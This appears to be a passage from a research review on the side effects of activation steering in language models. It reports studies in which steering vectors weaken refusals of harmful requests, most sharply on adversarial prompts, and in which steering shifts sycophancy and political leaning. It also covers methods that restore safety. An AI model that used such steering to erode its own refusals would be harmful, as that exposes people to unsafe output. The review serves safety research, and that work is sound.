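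The forecast is weak at finding the largest side effects. The top tenth of its predictions contained about a fifth of them, though it gave the right sign for at least 90% of those it found. Listing the behaviours that other vectors usually change the most was a better guide to size. When the researchers included all 67 behaviours, the forecast also no longer outperformed simpler methods in either Gemma model.

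Most of the remaining error comes from the probes. Ong and colleagues steered the model and gave the probes the actual change in its activations, which removed any error from $W$. This clearly improved the ranking only in Gemma-3-12B. But when they refitted the probes' directions to measured side effects, the scores for new vectors rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. Probes fitted on unsteered text can therefore recognize a behaviour there but misread activations that steering has altered, so the forecast also relies on a simplified picture of the model.

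### Behaviours close to the target

A broad survey may miss a problem that appears only on particular inputs. Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means the model remains fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. Control specificity means the model keeps behaviours closely related to the target behaviour. Robust specificity means it also keeps them on unusual or adversarial inputs.

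In the experiment on steering models to stop refusing harmless requests, the behaviour to preserve was refusing harmful ones. The fitting examples included harmful requests with refusals. The models mostly kept their general abilities, although one optimized vector cut Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 62% to 33%. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models handled safely before and after difference-of-means steering. The adversarial versions of these requests contained added text meant to weaken refusals.

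| Model | Plain harmful requests | Adversarial versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen, 7B | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama, 3B | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma, 2B | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Steering would have looked nearly harmless in three of the four models if it had been tested only on plain requests. Including the harmful requests in the fitting examples offered little protection, since leaving them out gave similar results.

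Goyal and Daumé found that the activations for adversarial requests lie closer to those for harmless requests than the activations for plain harmful requests do. This suggests that steering may affect both kinds of harmful request equally, but the adversarial ones start closer to the point where the model stops refusing. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score is above zero, plain harmful requests score 5, adversarial versions score 1, and steering subtracts 2 from every score. The plain requests still score 3, so the model refuses them, but the adversarial ones drop to −1, so it no longer does. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from plots of two principal components.

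The same failure occurred in a task unrelated to refusals. Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied passage when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The models then followed such passages more often, and they answered about as well as before when given no passage. But when the passage was on a related subject and didn't contain the answer, such as one about the 1996 basketball champions for a question about 1994, accuracy fell from 46% to 25% in the larger Llama model and from 25% to 4% in Qwen. The steering had made the models rely more on passages in general, including irrelevant ones.

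Some steering vectors do very little damage on the tests that researchers have run. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) examines a vector for a similar purpose in a model with 1.5 billion weights. It reports that, at the chosen strength, steering helped on 10.2% of inputs and hurt on none. MMLU accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.0%, which was within the margin of error and similar to the change from a random direction. Answers to questions given without a passage also hardly changed until the researchers raised the strength by half or more.

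### Side effects on safety and social behaviour

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured a wider set of safety-related side effects. They used five steering methods on three models to weaken refusals, reduce false or unsupported statements, or reduce social bias. They then tested each steered model on 17 data sets covering seven areas. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

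$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{d}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2},$$

where $y_d$ is the score on data set $d$ and the sum runs over the $n$ data sets outside the targeted area. Squaring the changes prevents gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also counts improvements as entanglement. A large change on one data set can still disappear in the average. If one score out of 16 changes by 20 points and the others stay the same, the result is only 5.

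Reasoning changed least, with entanglement below 2% in every case. The largest effects were on social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep chatting, and on moral and political judgments. A test of reasoning or general knowledge is therefore a poor substitute for testing these behaviours directly.

The side effects also depended on the model and the method, so a vector's purpose alone does not predict them. Steering against false statements made Gemma-2-2B choose more left-leaning opinions and Llama-3.1-8B more right-leaning ones. In the same Llama model, two methods that both reduced invented facts had opposite effects on how often it contradicted a text it had been given.

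Siu and colleagues tried two ways of limiting side effects. One was to reject vectors that greatly changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. The other was conditional steering, which adds the vector only when an input resembles those that need it. This usually gave a better balance between the intended effect and the side effects than steering without a filter. It worked badly for social bias, probably because those prompts resembled the ordinary ones used to set the condition. It also failed in one serious case, where Llama became more biased and more willing to comply with harmful requests when steered to contradict its sources less often.

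A steering vector's side effects may also depend on how the model was trained. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025), a comparison of steering against social bias, reports that steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. An aggregate score could hide this difference. It may arise because fine-tuning makes activations vary along fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more, but this is still a hypothesis.

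#### Steering during fine-tuning

Researchers can also add a steering vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, to try to prevent the model from learning an unwanted trait. If the vector already supplies the trait during training, the weights don't need to change as much to produce it. Earlier work recommended this method because it preserved general knowledge.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested preventative persona steering on three models with vectors for sycophancy and hallucination (a tendency to make things up). They fine-tuned each model on examples of the trait, with and without the vector. As they varied the steering strength, MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points and the text stayed coherent. The table shows the results for the hallucination vector.

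| Model | Compliance with harmful requests, no vector → strongest vector | Hallucination score with strongest vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |

Without the vector, fine-tuning on hallucinated answers seems to have weakened refusals considerably. The vector prevented much of this weakening but only partly prevented hallucination. Tang and colleagues conclude that it affected refusals more than hallucination, its target. The comparison is rough because the hallucination scores started close to 100%, which may have hidden some early improvement.

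This side effect was welcome, but the sycophancy vector's side effects were mixed. In Qwen2.5-14B, one safety test showed no change, another showed harmful answers falling from 67% to 61%, and a third showed unsafe compliance rising from 42% to 59%. Someone who ran only one of these tests could have concluded that the vector was neutral, helpful or harmful, depending on the test. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

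### Separating out the effect on refusals

If part of a vector weakens refusals and another part produces the intended behaviour, it should be possible to remove only the first. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, propose a method for this. They replace the steering vector $v$ with

$$v^* = v - \hat r\,\hat r^\top v,$$

where $\hat r$ is a direction of length 1 that they learn for each vector. They choose $\hat r$ so that the steered model gives refusal words at least as much probability on harmful requests as the unsteered model does. Two constraints limit the choice. The model's predictions on prompts about the target behaviour must stay close to those with the original vector, and it must not refuse more harmless requests. During the optimization, the weight on a constraint rises whenever the current $\hat r$ violates it and falls when it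 does not.

The test used three vectors for traits that are especially easy to steer, such as power-seeking. The table shows the share of harmful requests that produced unsafe answers, averaged over several kinds of adversarial prompt.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed from the vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
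| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the known refusal direction helped much less than removing the learned one. This is further evidence that a vector can affect refusals without overlapping much with the known direction. Kasneci and Li also co-wrote the paper that found the link between cosine and safety, so the new result limits the use of their earlier check.

On average, the edited vectors had 88% to 113% of the original behavioural effect. The improvement in safety also extended to kinds of adversarial prompt that Li and Kasneci had not used in the optimization. Compared with the original vector, the edited vectors hardly raised false refusals on ordinary requests, but in Llama they raised them by up to about 4 points on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

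Both constraints were necessary. In one test on Llama, dropping the limit on false refusals raised them 13 points above the unsteered level, and dropping both constraints raised them by 50. In another test, removing two directions instead of one made Qwen2.5-7B safer but cut the intended effect by more than half. The part that weakens refusals can therefore be usefully, but not cleanly, separated from everything else.

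In the Qwen models, harmful compliance was lower with the edited vectors than with no steering. If the edit had removed a harmful component and left a neutral vector, compliance would only have returned to the unsteered level, so the edited vector must itself increase refusals. The method has replaced one side effect with a more acceptable one, and Li and Kasneci's main tests do not show how it changes the dozens of other behaviours that Ong and colleagues measured.

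The first-order formula $\alpha\, g_j^\top J v_i$ also fails to explain some of their results. It implies that subtracting a vector has the opposite effect to adding it, but in Llama, both adding and subtracting the original vectors often increased harmful compliance. Ong and colleagues found only slight departures from a straight line, but they kept each vector's strength within a range where the text stayed coherent and did not use adversarial prompts.

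### Whether sparse-autoencoder features steer more cleanly

Researchers can steer with a direction from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary instead of a difference between average activations. Ideally, each dictionary direction represents a single recognizable feature. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) describes both methods. A dictionary direction doesn't come from contrasting two sets of prompts, so accidental differences between the sets can't contaminate it. But it can still overlap with other features, and later layers transform it like any other vector.

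Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered each of four models with 300 features, one at a time. Duan measured how consistent each feature's effect was across texts by comparing the change in next-word scores on each text with the average change. This measure equals 1 if the changes all lie along the same line. Duan also counted how many other features changed at a later layer, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

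Both could be partly predicted from properties of the feature that take little compute to calculate, such as how crowded its neighbourhood in the dictionary is. Duan used these properties to pick out features likely to steer cleanly, then tested them on new texts. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the chosen features were more consistent than those predicted to be messy (0.61 against 0.54) and disturbed fewer other features. In Llama-3.1-8B, they disturbed about a quarter fewer features for the same effect but were no more consistent.

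Even the features that Duan's method selected as clean had a consistency of 0.22 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.17 in Gemma-2-2B. In these models, the same feature can push the output in quite different directions depending on the text. The most useful warning sign also differed between models, so a rule learned on one may not work on another.

Choosing a feature to steer is also difficult because a feature can predict an answer well without doing much to produce it. Researchers often rank features by how strongly their activity is associated with an answer. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares one such score with the effect of small steering pushes. The score was typically 130 to 400 times too large, and in four sets of tests it had the wrong sign for 21–50% of feature–task pairs. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026)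 likewise argues that purely statistical selection is not the best way to find features for steering. It also describes an earlier method, SAE-TS, that uses a linear approximation to reduce the side effects of steering a feature.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 steering methods, including some that use sparse-autoencoder features, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used 500 concepts and combined eleven measures of side effects into one score. For a given intended effect, methods that take a direction straight from activation statistics or a dictionary, including difference-of-means vectors and sparse-autoencoder features, generally had more side effects than methods that learn the intervention by training. The concepts came from a list of sparse-autoencoder features, which should have helped the methods that use those features. So far,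 there is little evidence that sparse-autoencoder features steer with fewer side effects than other vectors.

### Steering compared with a written instruction

Yang and colleagues also compared steering with telling the model what to do. For each concept, a language model wrote a short instruction to place before the user's request. Some steering methods made the model express the concept more strongly than the instruction did, but all of these also caused more side effects. For nearly all adjustable methods, the side effects grew as the intended effect did.

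They then tested the methods on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows scores for three of the methods on Gemma-2-2B, all on a scale from 0 to 2. A-PSR is a trained method that adjusts the steering strength for each token.

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept, English → other languages | Loss of relevance, English → other languages | Loss of fluency, English → other languages |
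|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |

The difference-of-means vector added the concept to the output equally well in the new languages, but its damage to relevance and fluency more than doubled. Of the 13 methods that Yang and colleagues report in detail, 11 damaged relevance more in the new languages, and nine damaged fluency more. Most of these methods would have passed a test that checked only whether the intended change carried over.
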